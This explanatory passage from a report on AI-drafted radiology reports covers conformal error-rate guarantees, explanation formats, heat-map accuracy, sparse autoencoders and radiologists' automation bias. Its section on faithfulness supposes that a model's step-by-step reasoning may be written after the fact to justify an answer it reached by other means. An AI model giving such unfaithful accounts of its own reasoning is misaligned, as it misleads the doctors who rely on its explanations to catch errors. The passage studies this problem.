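Gui and colleagues repeated the experiment 500 times with random splits of the data. The average share of unacceptable reports among those released stayed at or below each target level. The paper plots its X-ray results as curves and gives no count of released reports, so a hospital can't tell from it how many X-rays its radiologists could skip. Gui and colleagues describe the power, meaning the share of acceptable reports that the rule releases, as satisfactory but lower than in their trivia tests. They attribute the lower power to the harder task and the model's limited training.

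On trivia questions, at a 5% error level, the method released about half of the acceptable answers from Meta's chatbot LLaMA-2-13B-chat, but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. The error guarantee held for both models. If a hospital's report-writing model were poor, the method would still limit errors, but it would release very few reports.

The size of the calibration set also limits what the method can release. With 150 calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/151, or about 0.0066. To keep 99% of released reports acceptable, the paper's example target, the limit at rank k in a batch of m reports is 0.01 · k / m. This reaches 0.0066 only when k is about two-thirds of m, so the method would release at least two-thirds of the reports or none. At a 5% level, the minimum is about 13% of the batch. The team found that 500 reference cases were enough for good power and that 2,000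 improved it only slightly, but strict error levels need more.

The later *ACS* (2025) starts with the least promising reports and retrains the score with what it learns about each rejected one before moving on. In simulations and question-answering tests with a 10% target, it released more acceptable outputs than the original method, especially when labelled cases were scarce. The gain grew when people also checked the rejected outputs and the method learned from their verdicts. This would suit a hospital, since radiologists have to read those X-rays anyway.

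*ACS* can also favour a varied selection. Otherwise, a rule that looks for the safest reports might mostly release those on normal chest X-rays, which are also the quickest X-rays for a radiologist to read. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses the same report-writing model and part of the same X-ray collection, but replaces the yes-or-no label with a graded measure of risk. It also gives credit for definite statements, because vague reports can look safe and could otherwise dominate the selection.

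### What the software accepts

A match on 12 of 14 labels is a loose standard. If a patient's only abnormality is a collapsed lung and the model reports a normal chest, its report is wrong on only two labels, "collapsed lung" and "no finding". The report still counts as acceptable, so a hospital could release it while staying within its error level.

In a milder example, from the paper itself, the generated report correctly described clear lungs and a normal heart outline but left out the mild degenerative changes in the spine that the radiologist had mentioned. It scored 0.875, above the release threshold of 0.592, and counted as acceptable. In another, the model described a normal-sized heart as substantially enlarged, and the method held the report back with a score of 0.194. In the same report, the model also described "little overall change" since the previous X-ray, whereas the radiologist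 had seen a substantial increase in cloudy areas in both lungs. The labels record whether a condition is present, not whether it has become worse, so this error alone would not have counted.

Kontogeorgis and colleagues tested how well such labels agree with doctors' judgments. They had MedGemma write ten reports for each X-ray examination. Two board-certified radiologists compared the 970 reports for 97 examinations with the images. For each of 12 kinds of finding, they recorded whether it was relevant to the patient and whether the report was correct about it. A report was admissible if it made no error on a relevant finding, so missing a collapsed lung would rule it out, but an error about a trivial bone change would not.

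By this standard, 39.4% of the generated reports were admissible. CheXbert's score, which measures how well the positive labels match the original report, had a correlation of −0.126 with the radiologists' verdicts (interval −0.339 to 0.093), so there was no sign that reports with better CheXbert scores were better. GREEN, a language model trained to count clinically significant errors, had the highest correlation of the 14 automatic measures at 0.700, compared with 0.372 for RadGraph and 0.273 for BLEU.

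The radiologists judged 30 of the 97 original reports inadmissible, so those reports were part of the problem. The study did not test Conformal Alignment, and it used a different CheXbert score from the one in the 12-of-14 rule. But that rule depends on the same labelling program and the same kind of reference report, and Gui and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with human verdicts.

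The guarantee is based on the CheXbert label, so errors in the label can make the released reports seem more reliable than they are. Suppose a hospital releases 100 reports at a 5% level, and 95 of them meet the CheXbert rule. If radiologists would reject a fifth of those 95 as well as the other five, the true share of unacceptable reports is 24%, even though the 5% level holds for the CheXbert rule.

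Using radiologists' verdicts instead would fix this but probably reduce the number of reports released. If 39.4% of reports are admissible, a rule with even a perfect score could release at most 43.8% of all reports at a 10% error level (39.4 / 0.9).

### Offering several drafts instead of one

The method in *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) instead returns a set of candidate reports for each X-ray and guarantees that a chosen share of these sets contain at least one acceptable report. The model writes one report at a time. The method discards a report if it is too similar to an earlier one or if the model gave it too low a probability, and stops when its confidence in the whole set is high enough. Calibration cases determine all three thresholds.

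The guarantee has two parts: at least a share 1 − ε of future sets must contain an acceptable report, and the calibration must achieve this with probability 1 − δ. The team set δ at 5%, so at most 5% of calibration sets would produce a rule that misses the target. Conformal Alignment lacks the second part because its guarantee averages over calibration sets too. The added protection needs more data. Each experiment used about 4,700 cases to set the thresholds, compared with the 500 that Gui and colleagues recommend.

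Quach and colleagues required all 14 CheXbert labels to match, a stricter test that still missed some errors. In one example, the radiologist described scarring at the top of both lungs and the base of the left. The method stopped at the third draft, which mentioned scarring only at the top of the right lung, because the labels don't distinguish left from right. In another example, the method returned five drafts for a patient with an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, and none was acceptable. Both examples used ε = 0.7, which allows up to 70% of sets to contain no acceptable report.

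A radiologist who receives such a set still has to work out which draft is right. Gui and colleagues raise this objection, and when they applied the method to trivia questions, more than 40% of the sets contained at least four different answers. Kontogeorgis and colleagues tested the method on MedGemma's X-ray reports and found that it needed 9.6 to 9.9 of the ten available drafts to reach a 70% target. A newer variant, SCOPE-Gen, needed about five but fell slightly short, at 67% to 68%. When the team calibrated on the radiologists' verdicts, the older method found no usable setting for the 70% target in at least 94 of 100 attempts.

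Only 77% of patients had an admissible report among their ten drafts, so no way of choosing among the drafts could have reached 80%. Few radiologists would save time by reading five drafts to find one they could sign.

### Checking one statement at a time

A report that is wrong about the heart may still be right about the lungs, so it makes sense to control errors for each statement separately. Quach and colleagues also tried this, with a method that highlights high-confidence sentences and guarantees a limit on how often a report contains any incorrect highlighted sentence. In the scarring example, it highlighted the normal heart outline and left the scarring unmarked. In the example with five unacceptable drafts, it highlighted nothing.

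The weak point is again the definition of a correct sentence. A sentence counts as correct if it has a ROUGE word-overlap score of at least 0.4 with some sentence in the radiologist's report. If the radiologist wrote "There is a small left pneumothorax", the sentence "There is no left pneumothorax" would count as correct, with a score of 0.73.

*IntroConformal* (2026) is a newer filter for vision-language models in general. It scores each claim in an answer and removes those below a threshold, which is chosen to limit the average share of false claims among those that remain. The choice is based on an upper confidence bound on the error rate rather than the rate observed in calibration. The standard bound, Hoeffding's, adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed rate, where n is the number of calibration cases and δ is the accepted chance that the true rate exceeds the bound. With 500 cases and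 δ = 10%, this adds about 4.8 percentage points, so the observed rate must be at most about 5% to support a claim of 10%.

Trying many thresholds on the same data also weakens the guarantee, a problem similar to the double dipping that selective inference corrects. *IntroConformal* tests each threshold at 10%, but its guarantee for all thresholds at once is only 17.0%.

Removing doubtful claims can also produce a report that is accurate but incomplete. If a filter deletes a correct sentence about a small collapsed lung, the share of false claims doesn't rise. *CARE* (2026), a method for medical summaries, therefore controls hallucinations and omissions separately. For hallucinations, it gives each calibration document a loss L between 0 and 1 and picks the least strict setting for which

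(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration documents and a 5% limit, the losses can total at most 4. The rule adds 1 to the numerator to allow for the worst possible result on the next document. The omission control depends on two settings, so it uses a stricter procedure that tests the candidates in a fixed order.

For radiology, separate limits on false alarms and omissions are more useful than a single error limit. A hospital might tolerate more false alarms than omissions for a collapsed lung, and the opposite for minor bone changes. But calibration needs someone to decide which statements are wrong and which findings are missing.

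### Averages that hide the sick patients

The guarantees so far apply to the average error rate over all the cases a hospital sees. Suppose it releases 80 reports on normal chests, one of them unacceptable, and 20 on chests with disease, four of them unacceptable. The overall error rate is 5%, as guaranteed, but the rate for patients with disease is 20%.

In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) test a detector that looks for AI-generated X-rays among images submitted to a research collection. A false alarm here is a genuine X-ray flagged as synthetic. They set the threshold with the same kind of conformal p-value, using 3,000 genuine images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a 5% false-alarm target. On 2,297 other genuine NIH images, the detector raised 110 false alarms (4.8%), which met the target overall. But it wrongly flagged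 9.8% of the images showing an abnormality, about four times the 2.4% rate for images with no finding.

The same study's separate automatic check of image quality was also uneven. It passed 83.1% of standard chest X-rays but only 47.5% of portable ones, which hospitals take at the bedside of patients often too ill to stand.

One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, comparing a new report only with calibration cases from the same group. This works for groups that the hospital can identify before anyone reads the X-ray, such as patients over 80 or portable X-rays. It can't work directly for patients with disease, because the report is supposed to establish whether there is disease. A hospital could instead group cases by what the draft says, for example separating drafts that call the chest normal from those that mention a finding. That would give a separate limit on the error rate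 among "normal" reports, where a missed disease does most harm.

Each group needs its own calibration set, which takes many labelled X-rays when the group is small. If 150 cases are enough for a group that makes up 2% of all X-rays, the hospital must label about 7,500 to find them. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tests overall and subgroup claims separately and makes a claim only where the evidence supports it. In two of its three imaging tasks, COVID-19 and skin lesions, its method certified overall claims about severe errors at a 5% limit. It could not certify the claim for squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. At a 1% limit, it certified nothing. By the rule of three, a hospital needs about 300 cases with no severe errors to show that the rate is below 1%, and it needs that many for each group.

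### Moving to another hospital

A different hospital has different scanners and patients, so its cases are not exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the guarantee no longer applies. Shahriyar and colleagues kept the threshold from the NIH images and ran their detector on 957 genuine X-rays from a collection at Indiana University. It flagged 568 (59.4%) instead of 5%. A second detector, built on MedGemma's image encoder, had performed almost identically on the NIH images, with 107 false alarms compared with 110 for the first. It flagged 15.9% of the Indiana images, so a hospital could not have used the NIH results to choose the better detector.

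Even saving the NIH images with ordinary JPEG compression raised the detector's false-alarm rate from about 5% to 82%.

Reweighting adjusts for differences in the mix of patients by giving more weight to the kinds of calibration cases that are more common at the new hospital. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration X-rays are portable, but half of the new hospital's are. Each portable case then gets a weight of 5 and each standard case a weight of 0.56. This requires no new reports from radiologists, but it reduces precision. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 360, so the 1,000 weighted cases provide as much information as about 360 unweighted ones. Reweighting also assumes that the model is equally reliable on the same kind of X-ray at both hospitals. It can't help if the new scanner produces images unlike any in the calibration set. Quach and colleagues mention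 weighting as a possible extension of their method but did not test it.

Recalibrating on the hospital's own cases is more dependable. In the JPEG experiment, resetting the threshold with 3,000 compressed genuine images cut the false-alarm rate from 82% to 6.5%. But the detector then caught only 486 of 1,000 synthetic images, down from 987, because compression had made genuine and synthetic images look more alike, which changing the threshold could not fix. Adding compressed and resized images to the detector's training recovered much of the loss. Across 13 kinds of image processing, the retrained detector's detection rate averaged 15 percentage points higher than that of the original detector with reset thresholds. Recalibrating a report-release rule should likewise restore the error rate, but the hospital may release far fewer reports unless the developer also retrains the model.

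The work needed for local recalibration depends mostly on how the reports are labelled. A hospital could use CheXbert to label 500 of its own past reports with very little work, but the labels would have the weaknesses described above. The radiologists who graded MedGemma's reports made 24 judgements per report, so 500 reports would need 12,000. They had time to grade only 97 of the 293 eligible examinations. The hospital would have to repeat the work whenever it changed its scanners or the report-writing model.

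The reports that radiologists write for withheld X-rays would provide new labels with little extra work. But these X-rays are not a representative sample, because the rule withheld them for having low scores, and adding them to an ordinary calibration set would break exchangeability. To keep the error-rate estimate accurate, a hospital would also need radiologists to read a random sample of the X-rays whose reports it had already released.

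## Do explanations help doctors tell right answers from wrong ones?

An error-rate rule limits how many bad reports a hospital releases, but radiologists still can't tell which of the released reports are bad. To help, developers often add an explanation, such as a box on the X-ray, a heat map or a paragraph of reasoning. In studies, explanations have raised doctors' accuracy mostly by making them more willing to accept correct advice. There is less evidence that explanations help doctors reject wrong advice, and some kinds made that harder.

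### The case for explanations and the case for testing instead

The argument for explanations is that a radiologist who signs a report has to answer for it and may have to defend it to a surgeon or the patient. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, call explanations essential if doctors are to get informed support from AI and still practise evidence-based medicine. If software reports pneumonia and points to the lower left lung, the radiologist can look there and give a reason for disagreeing, whereas a report of only "pneumonia, 83%" leaves just the number to dispute.

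Explanations can also expose shortcuts. The blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* examines which parts of an X-ray a network relied on most when trained to recognise an enlarged heart. A network that relied on a corner of the film instead of the heart might still score well at the hospital that supplied its training images, but fail elsewhere. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) write in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* that developers discard most models before the test phase because explanations show them to be clinically implausible. They also worry that doctors who cannot question a machine will become "mere executors" of its decisions.

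In the best-known reply, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to provide trust or transparency, or reduce bias, in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead, on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explanations for clinical use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* adds that such a requirement would in practice mean using a second model to explain the first after the fact, and the second model can be wrong about the first.

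Cinà and colleagues agree that when software highlights an area of a scan containing a kidney, nobody knows whether it recognised the kidney or reacted to something else in the same place. They consider explanations more useful for health records, where a highlighted glucose value has a clear meaning. They also agree that explanations cannot replace clinical trials, but see no need to choose between them.

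Validation can show that a model is right on 90% of X-rays, but not which ones it will get wrong. Explanations are supposed to help doctors spot those errors, so they need a separate test. Doctors who see an explanation should accept right advice and reject wrong advice more often than doctors who don't.

### Boxes and comparison images, with right and wrong advice

A team led from Johns Hopkins University ran such an experiment in 2022 with 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 practiced internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters of the 220 were still residents. The journal *Radiology* published the results in November 2024.

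Each physician read eight chest X-rays, first alone with a short note on the patient and then with advice from "ChestAId". The researchers presented this as an AI tool about as good as an expert, but radiologists had prepared the advice. It was right for six cases and wrong for two, which were chosen at random. The advice came with a randomly chosen confidence figure between 65% and 94%. The physician could accept, modify or reject the advice.

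Some physicians saw a box around the abnormality that supposedly led to the advice, while the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own.

| Advice | Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Mean time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Box | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 19.0 s |
| Right | Comparison image | 617 of 723 (85.3%) | 22.7 s |
| Wrong | Box | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 19.6 s |
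| Wrong | Comparison image | 62 of 238 (26.1%) | 23.5 s |

Some physicians saw each X-ray with correct advice and others saw it with incorrect advice, so the advice caused the drop from about 90% to about 25%. One patient had a dislocated joint between the collarbone and the breastbone. All 75 physicians who saw the correct advice with a box made the diagnosis, but only 3 of 23 did when the advice, also with a box, was for a thickened patch on the lining of the lung.

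When the advice was right, boxes did clearly better than comparison images. When it was wrong, the difference of 2.5 percentage points could easily be chance (P = .39), and the researchers caution that they had too few wrong-advice readings to be sure. They also measured "simple trust", meaning how quickly a physician came to agree with the advice or depart from it. Boxes increased it whether the advice was right or wrong. The physicians' ratings of the advice did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so they seem not to have noticed the effect.

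An explanation can raise average accuracy without helping anyone spot errors, as these figures show. If the advice is right 75% of the time, as it was here, physicians shown boxes would be right in 75.5% of cases (0.75 × 92.8 + 0.25 × 23.6), and those shown comparison images in 70.5%. The whole gain comes from cases where the advice was right. By the same figures, boxes would give higher average accuracy than comparison images for any tool that is right more than a quarter of the time.

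The stated confidence also affected the physicians, although it carried no information. When the advice was right, boxes helped non-radiologists more than comparison images did only if the stated confidence was high, and helped radiologists more only if it was low.

The experiment had no comparison group without an explanation or without advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an earlier study that partly fills this gap, in which marking the relevant area on the X-ray improved physicians' accuracy. Another limitation is that radiologists drew the boxes at Johns Hopkins, which were probably better than most that a model would produce.

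### Written explanations from generative models

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested advice from a real model, including its mistakes, whereas people wrote the advice in the Johns Hopkins study. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. The AI suggested one finding for each X-ray, and 70% of its suggestions were right. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained.

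Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. When the AI was wrong, however, participants with written explanations alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Wrong suggestions were most misleading when the explanation contained a lot of correct information, which made participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. In one example, the AI misled participants into agreeing with a wrong suggestion of bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, which it supported with a highly rated explanation.

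Heat maps and text worked best together, but only when right advice came with good explanations and wrong advice with poor ones. In those cases, participants with both were 6.3 points more accurate than participants with no explanation. In other cases, participants would have done better with no explanation, and a doctor can't know in advance which kind of case it is.

Participants liked written explanations best and heat maps least. They estimated that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same network made the predictions in every condition. They spent an average of 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation and 42.8 seconds on one with a written explanation.

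Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a more favourable result with specialists. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published teaching cases, each with a CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis. Radiologists who received the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (interval 5.3 to 19.2). Neither of the other formats produced a significant gain.

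Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists judge whether to trust its advice, but their figures for how often radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's only partly support this.

| Format of GPT-4's advice | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
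| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses agreed with a wrong first choice most of the time, perhaps because five named options look like a complete set. But step-by-step reasoning was no better than a bare diagnosis at preventing agreement with wrong advice (30.4% against 30.6%). When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, 94.0% of the radiologists' answers still matched it, which doesn't suggest that they were checking the steps. A match doesn't prove that they followed the advice, though, because some of them would have made the same diagnosis unaided.

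Part of the gain may have come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps raised its accuracy on the 20 cases from 75% to 80%. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists, so agreeing with it more often would raise their scores. When the team kept only the cases where the three formats were all correct or all wrong, the step-by-step version had no significant effect, but this check removed some of the cases where the advice could have made the most difference. The 23 radiologists in the step-by-step group also saw only four wrong diagnoses, which they judged 92 times in total.

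Medical training seems to offer some protection against trusting wrong AI answers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study of an AI tool for skin disease with nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians. Among laypeople, written explanations produced the largest improvement in accuracy, about 13%, when the AI was right, but also made them more likely to trust it when it was wrong. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among clinicians. Radiologists are also susceptible to automation bias.

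### How well heat maps match radiologists' markings

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a network's prediction. The most common method, Grad-CAM, uses the coarse grids of numbers that a network calculates on the way to its answer. Each grid, A_k, records where in the image the network responded to one visual pattern. The method first works out how much the score for a disease, y, would rise if the response to that pattern were slightly stronger, and averages this over all positions in the grid:

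w_k = average of ∂y/∂A_k

It then adds up the grids, using these averages as weights, and keeps only the positive values:

heat map = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A_k)

In the network Kayser and colleagues used, each grid had only 7 × 7 cells, so one cell covered about 2% of the X-ray. Software smooths each grid into a picture that looks much more detailed than it is.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* compared heat maps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and three others outlined it again to show how closely experts agree. The main measure was intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If a radiologist marks 100 pixels and the heat map marks 400, including those 100, the score is 100 / 400 = 0.25. A looser measure, the hit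 rate, is how often the hottest point falls inside the reference outline.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. In an earlier version of the paper, Grad-CAM's average overlap score was 24.0% below the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% below. For lung lesions, its overlap score was 76.2% lower. The methods did worst on small or irregular findings, where a doctor would most want help. Grad-CAM did outperform the radiologists on two findings, both of which tend to cloud larger areas of lung.

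Given one X-ray with a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, and one without, the network would rank them correctly about 97% of the time, but the hottest point on the heat map lay on the device in only 35.5% of cases. The researchers could not tell whether the heat maps misrepresented what the network was using or the network was using something other than the device, such as signs that the patient was very ill. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* quotes the study's senior author, Pranav Rajpurkar, as saying that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

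A radiologist can use a heat map to check whether the highlighted area contains an abnormality. The map can't confirm that the network recognised that abnormality, and a map that misses the lesion doesn't prove that the diagnosis is wrong. Heat maps are more useful to developers, who can look at thousands of them and notice that a network keeps highlighting the same irrelevant corner of the image.

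### Boxes that the model writes itself

A heat map explains one score for one disease, but a generated report contains many statements that are not fixed in advance, so each needs its own evidence. That evidence can come from the same model that generated the statement. Some generative models provide attention maps, which show the image regions they weighted most while writing, but *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns against treating these as valid clinical explanations on their own.

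*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) defines a grounded report as a list of sentences, each describing at most one observation, with boxes on the X-ray where appropriate. The model divides the X-ray into a 100 × 100 grid and generates the coordinates of two corners of each box after the sentence, the same way it generates words. The box can therefore be wrong even if the sentence is right.

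The team scored the reports with RadFact, which uses a language model, Llama 3, to compare each generated report with the radiologist's. It measures the share of generated sentences that the radiologist's report supports, which falls when the generated report includes invented findings. It also measures the share of the radiologist's sentences that the generated report supports, which falls when the generated report omits findings. When a generated sentence is supported, its box counts as correct if at least half the box's area lies inside the radiologist's boxes for the matching finding.

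Suppose a draft has four sentences with boxes. The radiologist's report supports two of them, and one of those two has its box in the right place. Grounding precision is 1/2 because it covers only the two supported sentences, while spatial precision is 1/4 because it covers all four. A radiologist reading the draft needs spatial precision, because the draft doesn't show which sentences are supported.

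| MAIRA-2's grounded reports | Private US hospital collection | PadChest-GR, a separate collection |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences supported by the radiologist's report | over 70% | 56% |
| Supported sentences with a box in the right place (grounding precision) | 68.8% | 80.2% |
| Boxed sentences with both text and box right (spatial precision) | 33.5% | 37.1% |

About 49% of boxed sentences in the US collection and 46% in PadChest-GR were supported at all (the third row divided by the second). The US figure is well below the one for all sentences there, probably because MAIRA-2 draws boxes only for abnormalities, while many of the other sentences are routine ones, such as "Lungs are clear", that are easier to get right. A box therefore shows the radiologist where to look but doesn't indicate that the sentence is true. RadFact, like RadGraph, treats the original radiologist's report as correct.

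MAIRA-2 dates from 2024, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra can locate some things well. Better boxes would make checking quicker, but they would not help radiologists catch omissions, because there is no box for a sentence such as "No pneumothorax" or for a collapsed lung that the report never mentions. The Johns Hopkins results also suggest that doctors often accept a wrong statement that has a box beside it.

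### Whether written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer

An explanation is correct if its statements about the patient are true, and plausible if it convinces the reader. Kayser and colleagues distinguish both from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. A model might answer "pneumonia" and then list true signs of pneumonia that played no part in its choice. That explanation would be correct and plausible but unfaithful, and a doctor could not detect this by reading it more carefully.

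In *Fool Me Once?*, a network first chose the finding, and a text generator then wrote an explanation based on the image and that finding. The team had trained the generator on sentences from real radiology reports in which radiologists linked findings to their evidence. The generator had therefore learned how radiologists justify a diagnosis, but nothing in this process required it to describe how the network had made its choice.

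Step-by-step reasoning is a better candidate because the model writes it before the answer. Each new word depends on the words already written, so the reasoning can affect the diagnosis. But the model could have settled on a diagnosis from the patient's history and then written steps that lead to it. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge, citing other research, that explanations can be unfaithful and of little help in verifying a model's reasoning. Their experiment measured how radiologists used the text, not whether it was faithful.

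Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the evidence that an explanation cites. If a model diagnoses fluid around the lung because "the left lower corner of the chest is blunted", they can replace that area with a normal-looking one and ask again. If the model gives the same diagnosis, the blunted corner probably did not determine it. The tests on chest X-rays and mammograms described earlier, in which researchers swapped or withheld the image, use this principle, and several models failed them.

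A radiologist can check each visible claim in a written explanation. If the text describes a 2 cm nodule in the right upper lobe and there isn't one, the radiologist has good reason to distrust the conclusion. Finding the nodule there is weaker support for the conclusion, because the diagnosis can still be wrong. The text also doesn't show whether the same model would use the next patient's scan or rely on the clinical history.

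### Looking for readable features inside a model

Sparse autoencoders let researchers study a model without relying on its own explanations. They record the numbers inside the model while it works, then use the autoencoder to try to break them into parts that people can recognise. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) did this with MAIRA-2 in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*.

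At the middle layer of its language model, MAIRA-2 represents each piece of text or image as a list of 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because each concept is spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list, x, as a longer list of 16,384 "features", f, and then rebuilds the original from it:

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

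Training adjusts W and b to make the rebuilt list x̂ as close as possible to x. The function σ sets most features to zero, leaving an average of 256 active at a time. This makes the autoencoder sparse, and researchers hope it will make each feature represent one recognisable concept. The team trained its autoencoder on MAIRA-2's internal numbers for about 158,000 chest X-ray studies.

The features come without names, so for each one the team gave GPT-4o 50 text samples, some that activated the feature strongly and others that did not, and asked it to describe the pattern. A language model then used the description to predict whether the feature would be active in up to 200 new samples. The team scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

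Of the 16,384 features, 288 (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. Some of the best had obvious clinical meaning, such as one that responded to the placement or removal of a chest tube (0.96) and another that responded to a twisted or calcified aorta (0.89). A third, which scored 0.93, responded to the word "however" in descriptions of findings, which reflects how radiologists write rather than anything in the chest. Several features had near-identical descriptions, including two for collapsed areas of lung tissue.

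The team had GPT-4o name the features from text alone because they doubted it could read X-rays. MAIRA-2's input can include a patient's earlier report, so a feature labelled "enlarged heart" might respond to those words in the old report rather than to the new image, and the label alone doesn't show which.

The team also tried steering, which means changing the features to see whether the reports change. They multiplied a feature's column of W_dec by 10 or −10 and added it to the model's internal numbers at every step. If a feature really represents chest tubes, adding a positive multiple should make the model write more about them and leave the rest of the report unchanged. Another language model judged both effects on 7,906 studies. The team reports "mixed success" that varied by feature. If steering became reliable, developers could use it to stop a model from reporting diseases it identifies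 poorly, or from inventing notes about phone calls to the patient's doctor.

Other researchers have used the technique differently. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) applied an autoencoder to an image encoder and built reports from descriptions of the resulting features, which keeps the text closer to what the encoder detected. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) continues the work on steering medical vision-language models.

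None of this yet gives a radiologist anything to check for an individual patient. An active "fluid around the lung" feature would show that the concept was present in the model's processing, not that there is fluid in the chest. Developers and auditors could use the features now. For instance, they could look for one that responds to a hospital's scanner and test whether changing that feature alters the diagnosis, which would be evidence of a shortcut. They would still need external validation to find out how many diagnoses the shortcut had affected.

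## Radiologists reviewing wrong AI output and false alarms

Most products that draft reports depend on the same safeguard as Northwestern's, a radiologist who checks each draft against the images before signing it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026), a review that offers professional guidance to staff who perform ultrasound scans, also makes checking every AI output a precondition for using it. Researchers have tested how well people check AI output by giving them incorrect output. Readers at every level of experience accepted many of the errors, and in one study they missed far more cancers when the software had failed to mark them than when they read without it.

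### Mammograms with deliberately wrong categories

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

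| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). When the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups did about equally well. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists typically got two or three of the 12 cases right, while very experienced ones got five or six. The inexperienced group was also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which would lead to unnecessary further tests in a clinic.

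The radiologists saw a suggestion before every rating, so the figures don't show how they would have done alone. Part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them. The share of wrong suggestions was also high, at 30%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the percentages directly to practice, because the study measured how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a working product. The review considers it plausible that generative models make the problem worse, since fluent text can sound more certain than it should, but it found no study that tested this directly.

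The bias may also have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors significantly less accurate whatever the label. Software differs from a colleague mainly in that it can give advice on every scan.

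### Editing drafts that contain planted errors

Editing a report is harder than choosing a category because an error may be in one sentence among twenty. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra et al., 2024) tested editing. One board-certified radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting either from a standard template with normal findings or from a simulated AI draft. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original reports and inserted one to three errors in half of them. Another radiologist then checked the signed reports.

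Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the drafts. The signed reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts (about 8 errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 without (about 11 in 29), a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few errors, a rough calculation allows for anything from 70% fewer errors with drafts to 75% more. The team did not report how many of the planted errors the readers removed, so the result is weak evidence of how well they caught hallucinations or omissions. Several of the researchers work for a company that develops radiology AI.

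The test software may also have made some errors easier to catch than others. It highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, real or not, so an invented nodule would stand out, while an omitted nodule would leave an unhighlighted sentence such as "No mass".

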